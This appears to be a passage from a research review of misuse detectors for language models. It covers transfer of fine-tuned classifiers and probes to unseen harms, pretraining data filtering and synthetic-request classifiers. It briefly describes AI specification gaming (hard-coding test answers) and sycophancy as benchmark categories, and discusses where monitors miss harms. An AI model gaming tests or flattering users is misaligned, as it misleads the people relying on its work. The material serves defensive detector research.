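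Martin and Roger also tested the more common case where a developer has a few examples of the target harm and many of a related one. They combined agent transcripts with increasing numbers of hacking conversations, and detection of rogue agents was still improving when the conversations outnumbered the transcripts by 14 to 1. The company's archive is much more imbalanced, with 199 mild harmful requests for each severe one, so the result doesn't show that a detector trained on that mixture would still learn from its twenty severe requests.

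The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, had a large effect on the results, and the best value depended on the data. Martin and Roger chose the rate that worked best on the agent transcripts after direct training, which a developer with no examples of the target harm can't do.

### Rules that spread and rules that stick

A fine-tuned model can learn its rule from the training examples and rely too little on the prompt. Martin and Roger found two failures of this kind.

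A model trained to identify conversations that were cyber attacks also started to flag chemical harm and misinformation, although its prompt was only about cyber attacks. This has been called "overflowing". The model had apparently learned to recognise harm in general. A company that wants to catch harms missing from its archive might welcome this, but it would be a nuisance if every alarm went to a team that deals only with hacking.

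The other failure, "sticking", is more worrying for anyone who hopes to add a missing harm later. After training a model to detect harmful requests, the researchers asked it instead whether the user was French. It kept answering yes for harmful requests, though it had answered the new question correctly before training. If the company learned of a new kind of dangerous request and rewrote its prompt to describe it, a fine-tuned detector might likewise keep applying the old rule.

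The remedy is to train the model on ordinary instructions as well, so that it keeps following them. The order of training matters. One experiment used 3,000 classification examples, each with a one-token answer, and 200,000 instruction examples with answers of about 4,000 tokens each. Training normally averages the error over all the answer tokens in a batch, so in a shuffled mixture the classification examples count for about one token in 270,000. Doing all the classification training before the instruction training avoided this. Most of the gain in detection survived, and in a separate test on the two failures the model largely recovered from both. Counting each classification token 125 times also helped.

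Training on one-word answers about cyber harm also helped when the 8-billion-parameter model could reason before answering, raising its AUC from 0.84 to 0.94.

### Insecure code and cheating

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They built a test set of 3,010 AI responses, half of which contain misbehaviour. The misbehaviour falls into three categories: safety violations, such as harmful answers or insecure code; sycophancy and bias, where a hint from the user leads the AI to a wrong answer; and specification gaming, where the AI exploits a loophole to appear to succeed without doing the task properly. For example, an AI might write code that contains the expected test answers but doesn't solve the problem.

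They then tested whether a detector could learn to recognise gaming from examples of misbehaviour that are easier to collect. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on safety violations in code. Its miss rate on those violations fell from 0.59 to 0.00, with a false positive rate of 0.03, but its miss rate on gaming in code rose from 0.49 to 0.86. After training on the full set of 153,581 examples, that rate was 0.70, still higher than before any training.

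A model trained instead on sycophantic answers to questions missed little misbehaviour of any kind, but it flagged between 64% and 93% of the harmless responses, depending on the category.

The miss rate alone gives a misleading picture of what happened, as the researchers' repeat of the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model shows. These are its results on gaming in code:

| Training data | Gaming flagged | Honest solutions flagged | Difference (points) |
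|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 46.6% | 10.1 |
| Safety violations in code | 10.1% | 1.0% | 9.1 |
| Safety violations in answers to questions | 55.7% | 19.1% | 36.6 |
| Sycophantic answers to questions | 84.8% | 79.0% | 5.8 |

A detector that raised alarms at random would flag the same share of gaming and non-gaming solutions, so the difference would be zero. The untrained model did little better. If half of the solutions were gaming, only 55% of its alarms would be correct. After training on safety violations in code, the model missed far more gaming, but 91% of its alarms would be correct. Because the untrained model had little ability to recognise gaming in the first place, the main effect of training was that the model raised fewer alarms.

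After training on harmful answers to questions, the model caught about as much gaming in code as before, with fewer than half the false alarms. This row is an exception to the weak or even negative generalisation to gaming that Yang and colleagues describe. Each row comes from a single training run and the test contains at most a few hundred gaming solutions, so differences of a few points mean little, but a rise from 10 to 37 points is harder to put down to chance.

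### Can both results be right?

Martin and Roger mostly reported the AUC, while Yang and colleagues asked the detector for a yes or no and counted the errors. If training lowers all of a detector's scores and the threshold stays the same, the detector can miss more of a new kind of harm even though its AUC on that harm rises. Something like this may have happened to the 8-billion-parameter model, although its yes-or-no answers aren't enough to calculate an AUC. If so, a lower threshold might catch some of the missed gaming, but a company with no examples of a harm can't work out how far to lower the threshold.

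Martin and Roger found transfer in a model with 8 billion parameters, but Yang and colleagues found poor transfer in another model of the same size and family, so model size alone does not explain the difference.

How similar the training data is to the test data probably matters more, but similarity can help or hurt detection. Hacking requests and rogue agents involve similar harms, since both include unauthorised access and deception, but a conversation looks quite different from a long agent transcript. Insecure code and gaming in code look alike but are wrong for different reasons. A solution with hard-coded answers may have no security holes, so a model that has learned to look for security holes will not flag it, which would be a case of sticking. Martin and Roger say that sticking didn't arise in their main tests because the agent transcripts were different enough from the hacking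 conversations.

This explanation fits the better transfer from harmful answers to gaming in code, but it can't be complete, because the model trained on harmful answers also did well on gaming in question answering, where the training and test examples look more alike. Its miss rate there fell from 0.37 to 0.35 and its false positive rate from 0.13 to 0.02.

Gaming is also harder to see. A side task takes up several steps of an agent's transcript, while a loophole may take up one line. Models that were prompted rather than fine-tuned also have trouble detecting it. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of safety violations but 21% of gaming. It also wrongly flagged 55% of honest solutions. A severe request written in plain words is more like the hacking example, while one that looks like routine professional work is more like gaming.

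Yang and colleagues did not add instruction training to the gaming test, and nobody has tried it there since. It is therefore unclear whether instruction training, which remedies sticking, would also have lowered the miss rate.

### Plain requests from eleven kinds of harm

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested finished detectors without controlling their training data. It compared specialised products with six general language models prompted to answer 0 or 1. Its 990 undisguised requests are benign, borderline (such as a rude question about the people of a US state) or harmful. The harmful requests cover eleven kinds of harm, with about 30 requests for each.

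The better general models separated the levels well. GPT-4 flagged 1.5% of benign requests and about 85% of harmful ones. NeMo, a product that prompts the older GPT-3.5 with more elaborate instructions, flagged about as many harmful requests but also 19% of benign ones. GPT-4 had a small advantage because the researchers used it for the first round of labelling.

The harmful level mixes grave and minor harms, and the results for individual kinds are more informative:

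| Detector | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Malware and hacking | Disinformation | Expert advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 100% | 97% | 70% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 100% | 100% | 70% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3, prompted | 100% | 90% | 70% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4, fine-tuned | 70% | 80% | 47% | 47% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 7% | 3% | 0% |

All six general models caught every request about weapons of mass destruction, the most severe in the set, and did worst on requests for expert advice. So a capable language model detects severe requests more reliably than mild ones when the severe requests are blatant. But 30 out of 30 is a small sample, and the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%.

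Llama Guard 4, which Meta fine-tuned for moderating content, missed three in ten of the same requests. Prompt Guard missed all of them, but its makers built it to recognise attempts to trick a model, not harmful subjects. Its result still shows what can happen when a company relies on a detector for harms outside its training. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that general capability matters more than specialised training. They ran their tests in early 2025, and current models are much stronger.

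Specialised detectors perform unevenly even within ordinary content moderation. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested a range of them against real platforms' rules. On Instagram's rules, their average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. The researchers suspect that developers have given some risks too little attention, although misrepresented identity may also be harder to recognise from text.

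### Probes on other people's data

A probe has access to everything the language model has learned, so it ought to generalise well. The results vary enormously.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to separate one set of harmful questions from a set of ordinary instructions. The probes were about 99% accurate on held-out examples from the same sets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of plain harmful requests from two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. Probes on the largest models, with 70 billion parameters or more, did no better than the rest.

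The researchers suspected that the probes had learned the wording of harmful requests rather than their content. To check, they changed each request's subject but kept its form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original requests and ordinary text still flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions. When the researchers also rephrased the harmless versions, most of the false alarms went away. Reliance on wording could also explain the harmful requests that the probes missed. If nearly all the harmful training examples are questions and all the harmless ones are instructions, a probe that relies on wording will classify a harmful instruction as harmless.

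*Before the Last Token* (2026) reports almost the opposite. Its probes caught more than 99% of AdvBench and at least 96% of HarmBench on all three models tested, although neither collection was in the training data. Differences in training data are the most likely reason for the contrast, since both teams used simple probes and the same two test collections. These probes also flagged a noticeable share of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process, so they may have caught some harmful requests because of the wording alone.

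Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more systematically in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*. Their probes read a model's activations while it reasons and predict whether its answer will be harmful. The researchers trained probes on each of four datasets and tested each on four, for seven language models, giving 112 combinations. The AUC was below 0.70 in 34 of them.

Probes trained on one collection, WildGuardMix, had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.96 on its own test set, but 0.31 to 0.88 on another collection, Aegis. An AUC of 0.31 is worse than chance, but that probe's output still contained useful information. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a small second classifier on how the output rose and fell as the model reasoned. When trained only on WildGuardMix, this classifier raised the AUC on Aegis from 0.31 to 0.80. When trained with examples from Aegis, it reached 0.93.

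Even a probe that catches nearly all examples of a new harm may have learned only to recognise its topic. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this with matched pairs, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic, such as spreading a piece of malware and analysing it after an attack. Probes on five models had an AUC above 0.99 on a broad mixture of harmful and harmless requests, but between 0.70 and 0.86 on 70 matched pairs. With the thresholds Schwarz had set on the original data, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

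The harmful request scored higher than the legitimate one in 83% to 93% of pairs, but that isn't enough to set a good threshold. Suppose the harmful and legitimate requests score 0.8 and 0.7 in a pair about malware, and 0.6 and 0.5 in a pair about poisons. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request about poisons will also flag the legitimate one about malware. Choosing new thresholds using matched pairs still left an average error of 23% to 33%.

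This may be tolerable for the most severe subjects. A company could flag every detailed question about nerve agents and accept that some come from doctors or chemists. It couldn't do the same for all of computer security, where many of its customers work.

### Nobody seems to have held out the worst level

None of these experiments removes the most severe cases from training and keeps the milder ones of the same kind. The closest data come from Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *BingoGuard*, who graded AI responses to harmful requests on four levels. For most topics, level 1 is discussion, level 2 gives general instructions, level 3 gives detailed ones, and level 4 gives instructions that somebody could act on directly. They tested several detectors on 988 graded responses, and these are the shares that four of them flagged:

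| Detector | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BingoGuard | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% |

Detection rates rise sharply with severity up to level 3 and hardly change after that, though they fall slightly for WildGuard and Llama Guard 3. So a detector that does well at one severity level may do worse at the next.

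BingoGuard's 96.7% doesn't measure how well it detects severity levels it wasn't trained on, because its training data included level 4. When Yin and colleagues trained it to tell safe responses from unsafe ones, they left out only level 1, the mildest. Including level 1 made the detector worse on other benchmarks, probably because the makers of those benchmarks would call such responses safe.

The detectors' scores give little reason to expect severe cases to stand out. Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard gave harmful responses at every severity level an average probability above 0.9 of being unsafe. BingoGuard's scores also put responses to the same request in the wrong order of severity for 80 of the 279 requests that had several responses in the test set.

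A language model may nevertheless represent severity without special training. In *Calling the Bluff* (2026), a simple classifier on top of an unmodified language model sorted harmful chat into five grades with about 91.5% accuracy. The researchers think the classifier relies on the emotional intensity of the text, which models learn about from news, fiction and social media. If so, it would be much less useful for a calm question about a pathogen than for a violent threat. The classifier was also trained on examples of every grade, so the result does not show whether it would recognise a grade it had never seen.

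There appears to be no published study in which researchers trained a misuse detector without the top level of severity and then tested it on that level, whether for requests to AI systems or for graded hate speech. The experiment would not be hard to design. It could follow the one on tropical cyclones, with BingoGuard's levels in place of air pressure:

| Version of the detector | Removed from training |
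|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No level 4 | All level 4 responses |
| Random removal | The same number of responses, chosen from levels 2 and 3 |
| No level 4 on weapons | Level 4 responses about weapons only |

Random removal would be the control, as it was for the cyclones. The last version, like the single-ocean test, would show whether severe fraud or severe violence can teach a detector about severe weapons requests. Researchers would train each version several times and set its threshold without using any level 4 responses, for instance by choosing the threshold that flags 1% of harmless responses. They would then report recall on level 4 as well as the AUC, because the gaming results show that the two can differ widely. The harmless test cases should include legitimate answers on the same topics, or a detector could pass by recognising the topic. With 250 severe test cases, a recall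 of 95% would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, small enough to reveal a serious drop.

Grading the responses would take the most work. Many of BingoGuard's training responses came from a model that produced harmful answers of no particular severity level, so somebody would have to grade them before removing any. Some level 4 responses would probably still remain in the training data, because agreement was only moderate to substantial when Yin and colleagues had several annotators grade the same responses.

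A good result would not show that the detector can recognise the company's worst requests. Level 4 differs from level 3 mostly in degree, with instructions that are ready to use rather than only detailed, and detectors cope best with differences of degree. A harder version would grade requests by how many people the help could kill, and would include some written in a polite, professional tone. Even then, the experiment would remove severe cases only from the labelled examples. The underlying language model's initial training would still have included text about poisons, bombs and epidemics.

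## Does removing harmful text from a language model weaken the detectors built on it?

Most text detectors start from a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of general text, a stage called pretraining. The maker of this base model may have filtered severe material out of that text, and the detector's developers may also have no labelled cases of it.

Gaps in the pretraining data and gaps in the labelled examples weaken a detector in different ways. Pretraining largely determines whether the model computes anything like the earlier feature $z$, the number of people a request could help to kill, while labelled examples set its weight $w$. If the base model has no such feature, a few labelled examples are unlikely to create one.

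Later training may not change these features much. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in four model families. Probes trained on a base model had a similar AUC on a chat model and a reasoning model derived from it. A gap left by pretraining might also carry over to derived models.

Filtering harmful text from training data is common. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexually explicit text and sensitive personal information before pretraining, and mentions plans to add further filters for individual harms.

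### Filtering out toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how filtering toxic text out of pretraining data affects detection. They scored documents from C4, a large collection of web pages, with the Perspective API, which rates text from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be toxic (profane, insulting or threatening). They then pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, removing documents above a different score for each model. Next, they trained every model on the same labelled examples of hateful and offensive language and measured its AUC on four test sets. They also measured how often the models produced toxic text before this extra training.

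| Documents removed from C4 | Share of text kept | Change in detection | Change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the least toxic | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Compared with a model trained on all of C4, even the strictest filter, which halved toxic output, lowered detection by only about 5% on average, but the loss varied between tests. On the hardest test, a set of adversarial hate speech, the AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.756. The detector therefore scored a harmless text as more hateful than a hateful one in about 24% of pairs, up from 16%. On another test, of subtle slurs against minorities, the AUC fell only from 0.911 to 0.902. All the models were trained on the same labelled examples, but this training didn't make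 up for what the filter had removed.

The smaller amount of text doesn't explain the loss. When Longpre and colleagues instead filtered out low-quality writing, detection improved by 1.8%, even though the filter removed more than half of C4. In a second collection, the Pile, removing all the code and mathematics (19% of the text) improved detection by 0.2%, while a toxicity filter that removed the same share lowered it by 1.6%. The smallest changes deserve little weight, though, because the paper gives two sets of scores for models trained on all of C4, and they differ by 1.9 points on one test.

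The 0.95 filter, which comes closest to removing only the worst cases, did little harm to detection. The large loss came when filtering also removed much milder text. This result is encouraging for a developer who wants to remove only severe material, but the Perspective score measures how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. Longpre and colleagues didn't report detection separately for the most severe examples.

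### Adding toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added harmful text to the training data instead of removing it. They kept the amount of clean text from C4 constant and mixed in posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content, in steps of 5% up to 25%. They pretrained two models of about a billion parameters on each mixture. The more 4chan text a model had trained on, the better it could classify a given text as toxic or not.

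To see how clearly the models represented toxicity internally, the researchers trained a separate probe on each of a model's 384 attention heads, the units that combine information from different words. The gain from toxic text was small. On average, the probes were about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate in the model with 25% toxic text than in the clean one. But the model with toxic text also had more heads with very accurate probes, and a detector can use only the best heads.

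Li and colleagues explain the gain by how a network stores features. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some of them share directions. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

which is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. Suppose the directions for toxicity and slang have a product of 0.8. A harmless text with three units of slang then registers as 2.4 units of toxicity, more than a polite but toxic text with two. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell sharply as the researchers added examples of it.

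A clearer representation also made toxicity easier to suppress. The researchers found the 30 heads that best represented toxicity and, while the model was writing, shifted their activations away from the toxic direction. They call this steering. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Method of control | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
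| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without steering, the model trained on some toxic text was more toxic than the clean model, which was trained on none. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its general ability to predict text suffered less. Steering became less effective again when toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data.

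The experiment can't separate the effect of toxicity from the effects of 4chan's other peculiarities, such as its slang. It also concerns insults and hate speech, so the result may not apply to calmly worded requests.

A model may be able to learn about harm without seeing the raw text. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used an AI model to rewrite harmful web pages so that they kept useful information and explained the danger. They also added examples of refusals and, in some versions, inserted a marker into harmful text. The earlier in pretraining they introduced this material, the more cleanly probes could separate safe from harmful text. The effect was strongest with the marker, which is less surprising because learning to predict the marker already trains the model to detect harmful text. Under ordinary use, the base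 model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful prompt.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered for knowledge instead of tone. They tested whether filtering could keep a model whose weights anyone can download from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from hazardous papers, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a classifier decided which of these documents to remove from the last phase of training.

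The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models scored at about chance on hazardous biology questions when they couldn't compare the possible answers. The filtering caused no apparent loss of ability outside biology. It also held up against 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over ten times as much as earlier methods of protecting models could withstand.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge, but not whether they could recognise hazardous text. The filtered models answered hazardous questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. This hints that they might also recognise hazardous text, since they could understand it when it was in the prompt, as it would be for a detector. But finding an answer in a passage doesn't require judging whether the passage is dangerous, and a detector may also have to judge a short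 request for help that comes without an explanatory passage.

Both the filtered and unfiltered models are public, so others could run the missing test by training the same detector on each and comparing recall at the same false positive rate.

### Recognising a subject the model never studied

The best evidence on recognition comes from Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and pretrained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They trained some models without any documents that a classifier judged to be medical. For others, they kept the documents but prevented the model from learning to predict the medical words, in one version by hiding those words altogether. The largest model with hidden words predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000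 of the computing power.

Rathi and Radford then trained a linear probe on each model to separate medical words from other words. The probes on filtered models were only slightly worse than those on unfiltered ones, and the gap was smaller for larger models. A model can apparently lose nearly all its ability in a subject and still support a good detector of it.

The filtered models did struggle to distinguish words in neurology papers from words in infectious disease papers. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model mainly separates what it has trained on from what it hasn't. That would be enough to identify medicine as a whole, but not to tell neurology from infectious disease, since both are unfamiliar. They use the same idea to explain why toxicity filters harm detection more. Clean training text still contains most of the words in a toxic message, just not in a toxic context, so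 unfamiliarity is a poor guide to toxicity.

For a misuse detector, telling harmful questions from legitimate ones on the same topic may matter most. A detector built on a base model that never trained on virology could probably learn to flag questions about viruses, but it might confuse a vaccine researcher's question with one from somebody who wants to make a virus more lethal. Schwarz found that probes on ordinary models already have trouble with matched pairs of this kind.

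*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) gives some reason to think that a model can still gain finer knowledge from filtered training data. It reports on Evo2-7B, a model of genetic sequences trained on filtered data. A probe on its activations could still partly predict how deadly different influenza viruses were, and did 77% better than the best probe on a general language model. But a general language model is a weak baseline for this task. A comparison with an unfiltered Evo2 would show how much the filtering reduced the probe's accuracy.

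In these text experiments, the probes and detectors had plenty of labelled examples of the material that the filter had removed. Rathi and Radford, for instance, trained each probe on about two million labelled words and word fragments. The results therefore don't cover a detector whose labelled examples and underlying language model both lack severe cases. Such a detector would have no labelled examples from which to learn to flag unfamiliar text. If it behaved like the networks that Kang and colleagues studied, it would give an unfamiliar request a score close to the base rate and let it pass.

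### Protection or recognition

The case for filtering is strongest for models that anyone can download. Their users can remove a separate detector and retrain the model to stop refusing, but they can't easily add knowledge that it never had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as promising for such models, and reports that it seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

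How long the protection lasts is less certain. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms, and expect an attacker's main obstacle to be collecting good hazardous text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that the effects of filtering could be reversed relatively easily in protein language models. That study used public data, so collecting it may have been much easier.

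The evidence that exposure helps comes mainly from toxicity detection, and more exposure doesn't always help. When Rathi and Radford built the classifier for their filter, they tried a base model with half its pretraining text drawn from medical papers. Compared with the base model without those papers, the F1 score rose from 0.830 to 0.834 on one set of documents and fell from 0.880 to 0.877 on another. The model without the papers had already trained on educational web pages, which include a good deal of medicine. Exposure probably matters most when a model has had almost none.

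O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, but that filtering effectively stops it from learning precise knowledge found in only a few documents. This would reconcile the findings, but it accounts for how models behave more fully than for what detectors can recognise. A detector of weapons requests may need some of that precise knowledge to tell a dangerous question from a routine one.

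### A filtered assistant with an unfiltered detector

A company that runs its own assistant could offer the public a filtered model and check requests with a detector built on an unfiltered one. The detector outputs only a score, so users can't ask it for instructions. If a user pastes a hazardous paper into the prompt, the filtered assistant may be able to use it, but the detector checks the whole prompt, including the paper, and could flag the request.

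The arrangement takes more compute than a probe on the assistant. If the assistant has 70 billion parameters and the detector 7 billion, the detector adds roughly a tenth to the compute needed to read each request. The company could reduce this by using a probe on the filtered assistant to pick out requests in the hazardous subject area and sending only those to the detector. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that the probe could make this coarse distinction, although nobody seems to have tested the combination.

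The developer also has to train the unfiltered model and guard it, because a thief who stole the detector might be able to turn it back into a model that answers questions. Training needn't start from scratch. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in pretraining, so a developer could restore the missing knowledge to a copy of the filtered model fairly efficiently. They propose giving such a full version to trusted users, and it could also serve as the base for a detector.

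Developers have already built a base model with extra exposure to abusive language. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examines this model, HateBERT, as one of four tools for filtering pretraining data. HateBERT is a version of the language model BERT trained further on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* also used a classifier trained on harmful text, in this case hazardous papers that experts had labelled. Filtering harmful text out of one model's training data in this way requires another model that can recognise it, so somebody has to keep enough of that text to train the second model.

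The company may not know what text was removed from its base model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering their pretraining data, but none gives precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. The company can train the same detector on two or three base models and compare how well each version works, but it needs examples of severe requests to test whether they recognise them.

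## What can stand in for the missing severe cases?

A company with no severe requests in its archive needs another source of information about them. It can use examples of related harms or build a proxy task from lawful data, as developers in earlier sections did. It can also invent the missing cases, specify how often they should occur, describe them in words, or treat anything unusual as suspect. Each substitute replaces the missing data with an assumption, and the detector will tend to fail where that assumption is wrong.

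### Writing the missing requests

Language models can write harmful requests on request. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this ability at Anthropic to train detectors of requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their method starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English that describes harmful and harmless material. For chemical weapons, the harmful rules cover topics such as acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the harmless rules cover household products and school chemistry, among other topics.

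The rules become a detector in four steps:

1. A language model that has learned to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests covering all the categories in the rules.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to each request, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software translates, rephrases and disguises the examples, so that the same content appears in many forms.
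4. The developers fine-tune language models on the results, together with a pool of ordinary harmless conversations. One model checks the user's request, and the other checks the assistant's answer while the assistant is writing it and can stop it partway.

The harmless rules prevent false alarms, and Sharma and colleagues found that examples generated from them also improved the detection of harmful requests by over 40%. Suppose a pupil's question about acids scores 0.8 and a weapons request scores 0.7. To avoid blocking the pupil, the company has to set the threshold above 0.8, which lets the weapons request through. If training on school chemistry lowers the question's score to 0.2, the company can set the threshold at 0.5 and catch the weapons request.

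The harmless rules for the chemical weapons detector also list counterfeiting money and running phishing scams. These are harmful, but the researchers wanted the detector to flag only chemical weapons. Listing them as harmless is meant to prevent the "overflowing" that Martin and Roger saw, where a detector of cyber attacks began to flag other harms. The detector therefore learns to ignore all other dangers, so a company would need another detector for those.

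Other developers have copied the method. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier that anyone can download, has 29 files of rules on harmful content and 17 on harmless content, divided into 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful-content policy also describes legitimate requests that come close to the forbidden ones. The policy on violence, unlike the one on weapons of mass destruction, has to allow for figurative language such as "kill for a coffee".

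### Results on real traffic

Anthropic's first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which made it unusable. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the rules on harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and trained a new version for chemical weapons. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, this version raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one public test but 26% of those in a much harder one, so professional chemists would probably have had more trouble than most users. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

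In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a successor on the same kind of synthetic data. A linear probe on the assistant's activations scores every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a fine-tuned language model, and the final score combines the scores from both. The team ran this system alongside the live service from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the language model, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

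The new design explains only part of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier system flagged only 0.073% of production traffic. The extra computing needed to run the assistant fell much further. The first system added 23.7%, and Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% for the new one.

We can learn almost nothing from the flag rate about how many severe requests the system catches. Suppose one exchange in a million is a real request for help with a weapon. A system that flags 0.05% of exchanges will flag 500 in every million, and at most one of those can be a real request. If the system missed every such request, its flag rate would barely change.

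The evidence on recall comes from invented requests. In one test, Sharma and colleagues disguised requests in ways that did not appear in the training data. The assistant refused more than 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. All of these requests were versions of ten questions about chemical weapons, which the rules cover thoroughly. The test is good evidence that the classifiers can handle new wording, but it can't show how they would handle a danger the rules don't mention.

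### What generated requests leave out

A generator writes the requests to which it assigns high probability. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, notes that common generative models concentrate on regions with plenty of data and represent extremes poorly. The models it discusses mostly produce images and measurements, but a language model may have the same tendency. If asked for a thousand dangerous questions, it could easily produce a thousand variations on the ones people discuss most often online.

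The rules help by forcing the generator to cover every category on the list. They can't force it to write like a person it knows little about. Suppose that 80% of real severe requests resemble the generated ones and 20% come from specialists who write in a shorthand that the generator never uses. If the detector catches 98% of the first group and 30% of the second, its recall is

$$0.8 \times 98\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 84.4\%.$$

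The detector would score 98% on a test made up of more generated requests. Translating and rephrasing the examples varies their wording but adds no new ideas about what a dangerous person might ask.

The checks may have the same blind spot. In Anthropic's method, language models write the examples, filter them and serve as the detector. If all of these models fail to recognise why a certain question is dangerous, the process will not reveal the failure. Filtering hazardous material out of pretraining data is meant to keep that knowledge out of a model, so a generator trained on filtered data may be especially weak at writing convincing severe cases. A generator that has this knowledge may produce harmful answers that are as dangerous to store as the real ones the company wanted to avoid.

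Real conversations also differ from generated ones in length and form. *Exstill* (2026) reports that when Google built a similar system, with a probe that passes about 8% of traffic to a larger model, the hardest part was moving from short inputs to long ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to production traffic could improve their classifiers. They also found that their probe stopped improving after about a quarter of their training examples, which suggests that more of the same data would not help it.

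### Turning an ordinary storm into an extreme one

Weather researchers have a better way to check the cases they invent, because a simulated storm has to develop according to equations. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) took real hurricanes that had stayed out at sea and looked for small changes in the weather a few days earlier that would have sent them into the US east coast. They based the target outcome on Hurricane Sandy, which turned sharply west in 2012 and devastated the coast.

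They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with corrections learned from past weather. Their method resembles training, except that it leaves the model alone and adjusts the weather. It starts with the real weather on a given day, runs a forecast and calculates

$$J = (h - h_{\text{target}})^2 + \alpha\,(\text{change to the starting weather})^2 + \beta\,(\text{jump in the first hour})^2,$$

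where the last two terms are averages over many points in the atmosphere. Here $h$ is the height at which the pressure is 1,000 hPa above the point where Sandy came ashore. It falls as a storm there gets stronger, and the target was an unreachable 1,000 metres below sea level. The second term keeps the starting weather close to what really happened, and the third suppresses unrealistic noise. The computer works out how each starting value affects $J$, shifts them all slightly in the direction that reduces it, and runs the forecast again. It does this 1,000 times.

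The method worked for all five hurricanes that the researchers tried. The table gives the lowest pressure at the end of the forecast, which was about 940 hPa for the real Sandy:

| Hurricane | Forecast from the real weather (hPa) | Forecast from the altered weather (hPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Fiona (2022) | 976 | 919 |
| Lee (2023) | 985 | 929 |
| Humberto (2019) | 984 | 936 |
| Maria (2017) | 989 | 930 |
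| Gonzalo (2014) | 986 | 922 |

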